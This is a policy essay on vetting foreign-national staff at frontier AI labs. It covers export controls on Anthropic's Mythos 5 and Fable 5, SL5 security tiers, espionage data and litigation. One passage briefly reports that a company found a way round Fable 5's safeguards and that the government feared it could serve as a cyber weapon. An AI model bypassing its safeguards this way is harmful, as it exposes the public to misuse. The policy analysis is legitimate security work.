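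Obama's order on classification makes an exception for emergencies. If lives are in immediate danger, or if defending the homeland requires it, an agency head or a designee may share classified information with people who could not normally receive it. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified afterwards. Nothing in the provision restricts it to citizens, so it might allow disclosure to foreign nationals at a lab.

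The theft of a company's model may or may not qualify. Stealing weights that could help a hostile state attack power stations looks like a matter of homeland defence, but stealing a commercial chatbot does not, and an official with an hour to decide may prefer to say nothing. If an agency settled in advance which kinds of theft qualify and who may approve a disclosure, it could tell the engineer from Bangalore about the flaw in her software on the afternoon the theft began.

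## Export controls and vetting without a clearance

The engineer from Bangalore may not be told who plans to exploit her password software, but she can still read and change its code and use the lab's models. Clearance rules govern whether she can hear the warning. Her permission to do the work depends mainly on export controls, which a different department runs for a different purpose. People often confuse the two questions because both seem to be about foreign staff.

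If the Commerce Department told the lab that it needed a licence to release its newest model to any foreign person, the Canadian network engineer and the engineer from Bangalore in the contractor case would lose access to the model because both are on visas. The German vice-president would keep access because he has a green card, as would the American investigator. None of the four could attend the classified briefing, with or without the licence requirement.

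### When access counts as an export

The deemed-export rule depends on whether a company has "released" technology or source code to a foreign person, and for AI models it isn't obvious what counts as a release.

The weights are the easiest case because anyone who can open the files has received the technology, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A customer who types a question gets only an answer, and the weights never leave the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is a release. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release. The rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

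The government's best reply is that access to a model may eventually give away much of what its weights contain, because a rival that asks the model enough questions can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The counterargument in the essay is that the same could be said of object code, which the rule leaves out anyway.

Lab employees can fall on either side of this line. A foreign researcher who only chats with an internal model is in much the same position as a customer, except that the internal model is usually more capable and less restricted. One who loads the weights to run experiments has clearly received the technology.

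Even a clear release often needs no licence. The Biden administration put model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, and foreign staff could then usually work with weights without a licence. But a model's answers can sometimes be controlled technology themselves, according to Just Security, and the risk is greatest in tests of whether a model can help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a foreign employee is testing a model and it explains how to build a controlled device, the lab may have exported that explanation.

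### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, and the company planned to offer it only to invited organisations for cybersecurity work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

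Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence for any export of either model to any country, or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. His letter was of the "is informed" type, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation.

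The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Another company, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that this technique could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

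Anthropic announced that the order covered "any foreign national", including its own employees. The letter was narrower, because the definition Lutnick used excludes permanent residents. An Anthropic engineer with a green card could legally have kept using both models if the company had not switched them off for everyone.

The order caused much the same problem for foreign staff on visas as a classified briefing they can't attend. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. A lab can ask an unbriefed engineer to change a password system without telling her why, but it can't ask her to repair a model she isn't allowed to access.

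Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and on 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn them. Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, for Mythos 5 only, he exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from a copy of the letter.

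So for the next four days, an Anthropic engineer on a work visa could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not the safer one. This makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about a public release to millions of people than if they wanted to keep foreign employees away from dangerous abilities. Wingrove and Metz (2026) interpret the continued block on Fable 5 in roughly this way in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The rule that Lutnick wrote for Anthropic's customers may have covered its foreign staff only incidentally.

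On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, but kept the right to reimpose them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. None of the promises it lists concerned the vetting of foreign employees.

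The legal basis for the letter remains doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have it. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it regardless of country, so a British engineer in San Francisco needed a licence just as a Chinese one did.

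These objections are strongest for customers and weakest for the lab employees who handle model weights. A better-drafted order covering only the weights might survive in court, and nearly everyone it restricted would be foreign staff.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed review by other departments. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as adding that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A lab with many employees on visas therefore has to plan for the possibility of another letter.

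According to Just Security's summary, The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported that administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which describes the same report.

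The effect of such a ban would depend on how the officials defined "foreign". A ban on everyone without US citizenship would shut out all the staff the clearance rule already excludes, but green card holders could stay if the officials followed the export rules.

### Technology control plans and graded vetting

Just Security argues for letting foreign staff keep working under a technology control plan, a company's written rules on who may access controlled technology and under what safeguards. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

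Under the proposal, the amount of vetting depends on how much harm a person's access could do. Most employees would only have their status checked and their names searched in the relevant government lists. Those who query unreleased models or run the weapons and hacking tests would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few people who could copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would be vetted most closely. For them, a lab could adapt the government's clearance guidelines, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

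The engineer from Bangalore would probably be in the top group because her software issues the passwords to the storage system that holds the weights. She may never query an unreleased model, and a lab that sorted people by job title could easily miss her because she isn't a researcher.

The review of contacts comes from the American rules on arms exports, known as ITAR. Under one provision, nationality alone does not prohibit access to defence articles, including technical data. For certain transfers, a company may instead screen its employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, or business ties. An American by birth who owns half a company in Shenzhen could therefore fail the screening, and a Chinese citizen who hasn't been home in ten years might pass it.

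In practice, the test won't neatly separate contacts from nationality. If a lab read "continuing contact with nationals" of China literally, the phrase would include an employee's weekly call to a mother in China. Immigrants will nearly always have more such contacts than their US-born colleagues. Clearance judges have the same difficulty, as in the case of the mechanical engineer with elderly parents in China.

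A lab has more choices than those judges, who can only grant or refuse. If a foreign government could pressure a researcher through his parents, the lab could keep him in his job with some inconvenience to him. It might let him go on training models but require a colleague's approval before he moved any large file. It could also take him off one project for six months while a problem at home passed.

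Just Security also recommends that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. In other industries, logging who opened which file is usually enough because the controlled information is already in the files, but a model can produce controlled information that nobody had written down, in answer to a question nobody expected. Logging prompts and responses would deter some misuse, help the lab detect violations and give it a record if it had to report a violation to the government.

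However, a log can't undo a release, because the employee has already seen the answer by the time a reviewer reads it. The log will also hold the most dangerous answers in one place, so the lab would have to guard it about as closely as the model and choose carefully who reviews it.

The controls also have to cover software that calls a model on an employee's behalf. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned companies in June that a coding tool or automated agent might route a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. The employee could then break the rule without knowing which model handled the request.

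### Hard cases for Chinese citizens

The law sometimes requires a licence in addition to vetting. Exceptions let a lab release certain controlled technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers citizens of China. The lab must file a separate application for each employee who needs a licence and include a CV, which officials check for signs that the technology might be passed on. Until officials decide, the lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work. Officials can also make approval depend on the safeguards in the lab's plan.

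Arms technology is even harder to handle, because the policy under ITAR is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A lab can't always predict whether a model's next answer will contain ordinary controlled technology, arms data or neither. Just Security proposes keeping Chinese citizens out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as some of the chemical and biological tests, but letting them use the model for everything else.

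That is a much smaller exclusion than the one Lutnick imposed in June, but it would still affect some careers. If a lab's most respected safety team works mainly on those tests, a Chinese researcher can't join it no matter how well she does in the vetting.

She could join once she had a green card, years before she could hold a clearance.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has drafted a more demanding scheme, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). "SL5" is short for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report for defences that could plausibly stop the most capable states. The group imagines an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, with a budget of up to $1 billion and years to carry it out. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though the group notes that contributors don't necessarily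 endorse the whole document.

Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels by its access to protected models and critical systems. The right-hand column of the table shows roughly which of Just Security's groups correspond to each level.

| SL5 level | Main requirements | Closest group in Just Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Ordinary nondisclosure agreement, criminal-record checks, account audits | Most employees |
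| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | People who query unreleased models or run sensitive tests |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, two-person approval of critical operations | Between the middle and top groups |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of weights, restrictions after leaving, the most intensive monitoring | People who could copy weights or disable safeguards |

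Employees at every level would fill in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The lab would rescreen them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. On paper this is stricter than the federal system. Vetted people in that system update their questionnaire every five years, according to Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues in *The Personnel Vetting Process*.

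The government checks vetted people continuously between questionnaires, against records on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity and crime, among others. A lab can search only the sources legally open to a private company. It can ask an applicant whether a foreign official has ever approached her, but it can't look up whether an intelligence agency has seen her name in an intercepted message. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" for this reason and leave open whether it can ever be good enough against the adversary they describe.

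The SL5 draft also leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens. An appendix lists equivalent standards for non-citizens and foreign offices as an open question, which is a large gap in a standard for labs where half the researchers may be foreign. Just Security is clearer on nationality but gives less detail about how the top group would be vetted. A lab could reasonably take the levels from the SL5 draft and use Just Security's review of contacts to vet the people in them.

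The draft's term "SenL-5 clearance" could mislead a foreign employee. It refers to a permission, granted by the lab itself, that is required to enter the most protected areas without an escort. It is not a security clearance, and an agency wouldn't accept it as one.

A later draft from the SL5 Task Force describes two routes for the highest levels of vetting. Labs could run the five-level system themselves, or the government could investigate and judge the employees under its own authority. The group considers government vetting stronger, but that route would need the government's cooperation and possibly a new law.

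### What Memorandum 11 offers

Trump had made some of that cooperation possible on 5 June 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic. Section 4(c) of the White House memorandum, often called Memorandum 11, orders the partnerships with "willing" companies, in which agencies *may* share threat intelligence and help vet personnel. The agencies may also run joint mock attacks, support security research, help protect data centres and provide the kind of technical support that defence contractors get.

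Since none of these is compulsory, an agency could meet the order by testing a lab's defences without vetting anyone. Trump also left "assisting with personnel vetting" undefined. An agency might search its own files for the names of a lab's candidates, or only teach the lab's investigators what to look for. Searching the files would fill the gap that worries the SL5 Task Force, but the government would also be collecting the names of private employees, many of them foreign, who had never applied to work for it.

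Agencies have to carry out the memorandum consistently with existing law, so it does not change the citizenship rule. It also gives companies and employees no rights that they could enforce in court.

The agencies' 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. For other tasks with the same deadline, such as a strategy for managing AI risks, Trump told them to submit a document to the White House for review before publication. Section 4(c) does not require this, so an agency and a lab could have agreed on a partnership by October without announcing it. Even a public announcement would not settle whether the partnership included vetting, or whether foreign employees could benefit from it.

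Access to threat intelligence also comes with some political conditions. In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, former National Security Agency official Vinh Nguyen describes it as one of the incentives the government offers AI companies, alongside lucrative contracts. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Trump orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. An agency head may waive this requirement for up to a year for certain reasons, including threat-intelligence sharing. A lab in a long dispute with the Pentagon could therefore lose the contract that supports its facility clearance and depend on a temporary waiver to keep receiving threat warnings.

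By the same date in October, officials also had to start work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, which resembles the reserve corps that the Institute for Law & AI proposed. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, observes that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve would work. Trump also didn't specify whether reserve members must be citizens.

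### California's law on background reports

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act restricts background checks. If a lab pays an outside firm to investigate someone for a job, it must disclose in writing what the inquiry will cover and get the person's written permission. The person also has the right to request a copy of the report.

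Letting candidates read the reports written about them is a sensible protection for ordinary jobs, because investigators confuse people with similar names and a candidate can point out the mistake. It suits a search for spies less well. Suppose an investigator learns that an applicant met a known intelligence officer twice in Vienna. She may have a good explanation, but if she is a spy, the intelligence service she works for can learn from the report which meetings someone noticed.

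Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". The disclosure duties apply to reports from third parties, so a lab might avoid them by using its own investigators, but other state rules on privacy and automated decisions could still limit what it collects. The SL5 Task Force is unsure whether the monitoring it wants is feasible in California and Illinois.

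Just Security suggests that a government agency do the sensitive part of the check, keep its findings and send the lab only a recommendation about access. The lab would then hold no secret report that the employee could ask to see. Congress could also override the procedural parts of state law for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the other protections in place.

Keeping the findings inside the government would protect sources and spare the lab from holding intelligence that it isn't cleared to hold. But it would leave the employee with less recourse than a clearance applicant, who can contest a refusal before a judge. A lab engineer whom an agency advises against might learn only that her access had changed, and neither she nor her manager could correct a case of mistaken identity that they didn't know about.

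A manager who receives a "no" without reasons is unlikely to overrule it, even if the agency calls it advice, because he would have to explain why he ignored the warning if the engineer later leaked something. The agency could make the process less unfair to the engineer by giving her an unclassified summary of the reasons where possible and letting a second official, who did not make the original recommendation, hear her reply. Some cases would still be too sensitive for a summary. A refusal can also alert a real spy, who will suspect that the government knows about her if she has passed every other check.

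### Sharing unclassified warnings with vetted staff

Passing any of these checks does not entitle a foreign employee to classified information, even if a federal agency did the checking and recommended her for the most sensitive job in the lab. Federal vetting alone does not give the government's own workers access either. Walsh and colleagues describe "public trust" positions, whose holders go through federal vetting but do not need classified information for their work.

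Vetting could still help with warnings that are sensitive but unclassified. An agency can publish a warning if it expects foreign intelligence services to get it anyway. If a leak would damage national security, the agency will probably classify the warning, and vetting then can't help a foreign national. Some information falls between these cases because it could do some harm if it spread but doesn't meet the test for classification. Examples might include an unpatched flaw in a company's software, details of a break-in at a rival lab, or the fake profiles a recruiter is currently using.

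A list of vetted employees would be a better basis for an agency's decision to share such information than the lab's foreign offices or its employees' citizenship. The agency and the lab could agree that 40 named people, of any nationality, may receive such warnings and must keep them confidential.

Most of the extra safety would come from telling fewer people rather than from vetting them. Suppose each employee independently has a 0.1 percent chance (an invented figure) of leaking a given warning. If the agency tells all 3,000 people at a company, the chance of at least one leak is about 95 percent. If it tells 40, the chance is about 4 percent, and good vetting that halves each person's risk would lower it to about 2 percent.

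So an agency could share more with a few well-chosen foreign engineers without waiting for a five-level vetting system. Officials may still insist on the vetting, because they would have to defend their choice of recipients if a warning leaked.

In the contractor case, the agency could use a restricted warning to direct the Canadian network engineer first to the companies that maintain network equipment, so that he doesn't waste a week on the company that services the lifts. The agency might refuse to share even this if only two or three contractors fit the description and the foreign intelligence service could identify the source.

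The lab can give vetted staff some information without asking an agency. Suppose the investigator finds unexplained copying in the lab's own logs during a search he would have made anyway. The lab may show his findings to the engineer from Bangalore right away, unless they contain controlled technology she would need a licence to see.

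## Whether nationality predicts insider risk

When officials limit access by citizenship, they are partly using a passport as a guide to insider risk, the chance that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage. The case for doing this at AI labs runs roughly as follows:

- Some governments can compel their citizens to help intelligence services, or pressure them through their families.
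- Staff at frontier labs hold secrets those governments want.
- Vetting can't reliably show who is under pressure.
- Nationality is therefore a fair ground for limiting access.

The conclusion could be wrong even if everything above it is true, because it also depends on how much more of a risk foreign staff pose than the citizens who would replace them, and on whether the lab has a cheaper way to prevent theft.

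### What Beijing can demand of its citizens

The usual evidence that China can compel its citizens to help its intelligence agencies is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask citizens for "necessary" help, and Article 10 lets them work both inside and outside China. Anyone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime. Article 8, however, requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect human rights.

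The law contains no exemption for citizens abroad, and experts disagree about how far it reaches outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that it could be read to cover all Chinese citizens, even those living abroad. Murray Scot Tanner, an expert on Chinese security law, argued in Lawfare in 2017 that it turned citizens' older duties to help catch spies into a duty to help China's own spies. Lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, acting for the telecoms company Huawei, told American regulators in 2018 that the law did not reach Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. But that opinion concerned companies, and it is much easier to argue that the law doesn't cover a subsidiary registered in Texas than that it doesn't cover a Chinese citizen living there.

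Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, thought the Zhong Lun lawyers had missed the point because Chinese courts don't restrain the Communist Party, so the statute's wording reveals little about what officials can make people do. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center reads Article 7 more narrowly than most American politicians do, but he also doubts that its wording matters much. If Clarke and Daum are right, repealing the law would hardly change what Chinese officials could make a Chinese engineer in San Francisco do.

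China can't enforce Article 7 in California, but it can question the engineer when she flies home, or visit her parents. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official return to China from New Jersey. The people behind the campaign had flown his elderly father to the United States to deliver the message.

This is good evidence that the Chinese state pressures people through their relatives, but weaker evidence for deciding access by citizenship. A Chinese citizen who naturalises in the United States loses Chinese nationality and any duty under Article 7, but if her parents still live in China, the state can still pressure her through them. A colleague who is still a Chinese citizen has the legal duty, but may be much harder to pressure if he has no close family in China and no plans to go back.

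The argument also covers only a few countries, but the clearance rule excludes Canadians and Chinese citizens alike.

### Valuable secrets and unreliable vetting

Few people dispute that lab staff know things worth stealing. According to Defense One, H.R. McMaster described Chinese efforts to embed spies and other researchers in American companies at the House hearing in July 2026, and complained that counterterrorism had drawn away the people who tracked them.

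Limits on access protect a lab's model weights much better than they protect ideas that several hundred people need for their work. A lab can let only a handful of people have the access needed to copy the weights. But a researcher may be able to remember a training method and take it to any new employer, foreign or American, without copying a file.

The doubts about vetting are also well supported. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. Even an accurate check can be out of date a month later if police in the person's home country start pressuring a relative.

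However, Ames was a US citizen born in Wisconsin, so vetting can miss spies among citizens too. The sensible response is to limit what any one employee can do unnoticed. Unreliable vetting would support a nationality rule only if the spies it misses were disproportionately foreign.

### Who has been caught

The longest record comes from PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), by PERSEREC researcher Katherine Herbig, covers 209 people and is based on public sources. It includes classic spies, but also leakers, unregistered foreign agents, economic spies and people who broke export laws.

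All 209 people in the study were Americans by design, so it can't show whether foreigners spy more. In the previous edition (2008), Herbig found that Americans who had started spying since 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised, to have foreign ties and to act from divided loyalties. That supports paying some attention to foreign connections. She also found that 37 percent of these more recent spies had no security clearance. The government had investigated and approved the other 63 percent.

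That figure is easy to over-read because cleared citizens were the people with access to classified documents, and millions of them never sold any.

Two thirds of the post-1990 spies volunteered, which suggests that most were not loyal employees whom a foreign state forced to steal. Laws that compel cooperation have little bearing on volunteers, and foreign ties may matter more through sympathy or opportunity than through threats.

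Two recent cases involving China show the same mixture of native-born and naturalized citizens, and the citizenship rule would have stopped neither man. Korbein Schultz, an American-born army intelligence analyst, sold military documents to a contact in China and was sentenced to seven years in prison in 2025. Jinchao Wei, a navy sailor born in China, was applying for US citizenship when a Chinese intelligence officer approached him. He kept his clearance and continued selling information after he became a citizen, and a jury convicted him in 2025.

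The best-known comparison of immigrants and the native-born is Alex Nowrasteh's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration. Nowrasteh identified 1,485 offenders from 1990 to 2019, of whom 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin. He put the yearly chance that a foreign-born person would commit such a crime and be identified at about 1 in 2.2 million, against 1 in 13.1 million for a native-born American.

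So the foreign-born rate was about six times as high, in a study whose author had no obvious motive to find this. The difference should be taken seriously even though both rates are very low. They are averages over whole populations, including farm workers and children, and a foreign intelligence service is far more interested in an engineer with access to model weights.

The ratio can't be applied directly to a lab. "Foreign-born" includes naturalised citizens, who are eligible under the clearance rule. Mexico is among the five most common countries of birth in Nowrasteh's data, which suggests that his category covers much more than spying in the ordinary sense. Government was the victim in more than four fifths of cases, and the clearance rule already keeps most foreigners away from government secrets, which probably makes them look safer than they would be with equal access.

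The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collected 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. About half involved Chinese military or government employees, 41 percent involved private Chinese citizens and about 10 percent involved people who weren't Chinese. A survey limited to Chinese espionage was likely to find mostly Chinese perpetrators, and many of them were hackers who worked from China and did not seek jobs at American companies.

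These counts all depend on whom investigators suspected. If the FBI watches Chinese engineers more closely, it will catch more of the guilty ones and also charge more of the innocent. Andrew Chongseh Kim, a law professor, found some sign of this in a 2018 study of 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. Prosecutors never proved spying or a similarly serious crime against about one in five defendants with Asian names, compared with about one in ten with Western names. Uneven suspicion could explain part of Nowrasteh's sixfold gap, though it would have to be very uneven to explain all of it.

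### Linwei Ding and the theft of AI secrets

There have been too few prosecutions over AI secrets to draw statistical conclusions, so the argument relies mostly on one case. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI data centres. From May 2022 he copied text from confidential files into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's monitoring did not detect this for about a year.

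Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another while he was still employed by Google. He spent months in China, and a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he seemed to be at work. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

Anyone who thinks nationality matters can fairly cite this case. Ding's connections gave him investors, a market and a Shanghai talent programme to apply to, all of which an American colleague would have found harder to come by. But the trial was much more about Ding's ambition to get rich than about coercion, so the intelligence law was irrelevant.

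Other employees have stolen for American rivals. Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer on Google's self-driving car project, took files before going on to lead similar work at Uber, and pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret. The two thefts looked much alike from the lab's side. Shortly before leaving, each man downloaded files he had no current need for, and a control that stopped one theft would probably have stopped the other. The consequences can differ, because a rival in California, unlike a foreign government, is subject to American law.

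### Three times the risk

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 in every 10,000 citizens at AI labs would steal secrets if they had the chance, compared with 6 in every 10,000 foreign nationals. Foreign nationals would then be three times as likely to steal, but a lab that excluded them all would bar 9,994 people who would not steal for every 6 who would.

Excluding foreign nationals doesn't bring the risk to zero either, because the citizens who replace them also pose some risk. The table compares a lab with 1,000 researchers, 600 of them foreign nationals, which is within Hammond's estimated range, to a lab that has replaced all 600 with citizens. The last two rows assume that both labs add controls, such as two-person approval for large transfers, that stop nine in ten thefts.

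| | 600 foreign nationals, 400 citizens | 1,000 citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Expected thieves | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Chance of at least one | 36% | 18% |
| Expected successful thefts, with controls | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Chance of at least one, with controls | 4.3% | 2.0% |

Replacing the foreign staff roughly halves the danger. The controls cut it by about nine tenths and exclude nobody.

A serious argument for exclusion is that counting harmless people treats a theft as an ordinary loss. If a hostile state got the weights of a model that can find flaws in power grids, it could cause many billions of dollars in damage or kill people. Without controls, replacing 600 people prevents 0.24 expected thefts. If a theft does $10 billion in damage, that is worth $2.4 billion, or $4 million for each person excluded. Few engineers would cost that much to lose, so on these numbers exclusion is financially worthwhile,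 however unfair it is to the 9,994 who are harmless.

The reply is much weaker once the controls are in place, because the exclusion then prevents only 0.024 expected thefts, a benefit of $400,000 per person excluded. The 600 experienced people lost would include the engineer from Bangalore, who could fix her password software in an afternoon. Losing them could also make the lab easier to break into from outside, and a rise of 2.4 percentage points in the chance of a successful break-in would cancel the whole gain.

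Controls can also fail, and nobody has measured a 90 percent success rate for them against a determined state. The case for excluding foreign nationals is therefore strongest for the few jobs whose holders could defeat the controls. A lab might need only 20 custodians of its weights, and it could fill those posts with citizens at a modest cost.

Even there, nationality may be the wrong criterion, because an average of 6 in 10,000 can combine groups with very different rates. Suppose a tenth of the foreign staff have close relatives within a hostile government's reach and a rate of 42 in 10,000, while the rest have the same rate as citizens. The average is still 6 in 10,000. Replacing a Canadian who has no such relatives with a citizen would not reduce the lab's risk, whereas the lab could identify nearly all of the extra risk by checking each person's contacts.

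### The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's staff

The argument from nationality reached a court on 9 March 2026, when Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of certain defence work. The Pentagon had applied the label after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said it had no ties to any adversary and had gone to great lengths to keep adversaries from using its technology, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

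Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, responded in a sworn declaration on 17 March. One of his complaints was that Anthropic employs many foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens who might obey China's National Intelligence Law. In the same declaration, he excused other labs' foreign staff because of assurances from those labs' leaders.

That distinction is hard to follow. If Beijing can force an engineer to copy files, it can do so whether or not her chief executive is on good terms with the Pentagon. Assurances would help only if they committed a company to particular safeguards, and the safeguards would then provide the protection. Ramasamy, on behalf of Anthropic, and Hammond both objected that the complaint also applied to other labs.

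Michael had also raised the matter late. The designation, dated 3 March, rested on a four-page memorandum he had written the day before. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the memorandum as covering Anthropic's supposed ability to disable or alter its models, its contract terms and its hostility in the press. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for *intelligence*, whose office would be a natural place to judge a threat from foreign spies. The department instead used the assessment by Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

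On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. Her 59-page order does not discuss Anthropic's foreign staff or the National Intelligence Law. She drew on Michael's 17 March declaration for other points and described it as written after the decision it was meant to explain. She found that, by the time of her ruling, "trust" was the only factor specific to Anthropic that the government relied on.

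Lin therefore neither accepted nor rejected the argument about nationality. Her reading of the statute leaves some room for it, because she took the law to be aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention "foreign intelligence" as a source of that danger. An engineer working secretly for Beijing would fit that description far better than a company that argues openly about its contract. But the government would need some evidence about the engineer, and Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

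The Pentagon won a parallel case over a second designation, made under a different statute. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas followed the statute in defining the risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person" might sabotage a system or extract data from it. A coerced employee would clearly count. But Katsas didn't mention foreign staff when he summed up the majority's reasons. He relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and on the dispute over Claude's use in a military operation.

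Both cases are unfinished. The government appealed against Lin's preliminary order of March, and the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost by two votes to one. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

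### Chinese scientists at the national laboratories

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has made the most direct case for excluding people by nationality. In January 2026 he and ten other Republican senators urged Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from all sites, information and technology at the national laboratories. The work of these Energy Department research centres ranges from nuclear weapons design to open physics. The senators were worried about the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's large AI project at the laboratories.

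In their letter, as reported by The Washington Times (2026), the senators wrote that the department had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals for access to the laboratories in recent years. That count excluded permanent residents, so the true number was higher. The senators argued that screening so many people could overwhelm the department's counterintelligence staff, and that the staff can't tell which applicants have links to a Communist Party of 98 million members anyway. They wrote that even a scientist with no such links "can be compelled in one way or another by the regime".

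Cotton's position is easier to defend than a similar ban at a private lab would be, because the government owns the laboratories and can decide whom it hosts. A visiting scholar is also usually easier to do without than the engineer who runs a company's password system. The concern about overload is practical too, since a department that can vet 500 people properly may learn very little about each of 3,200.

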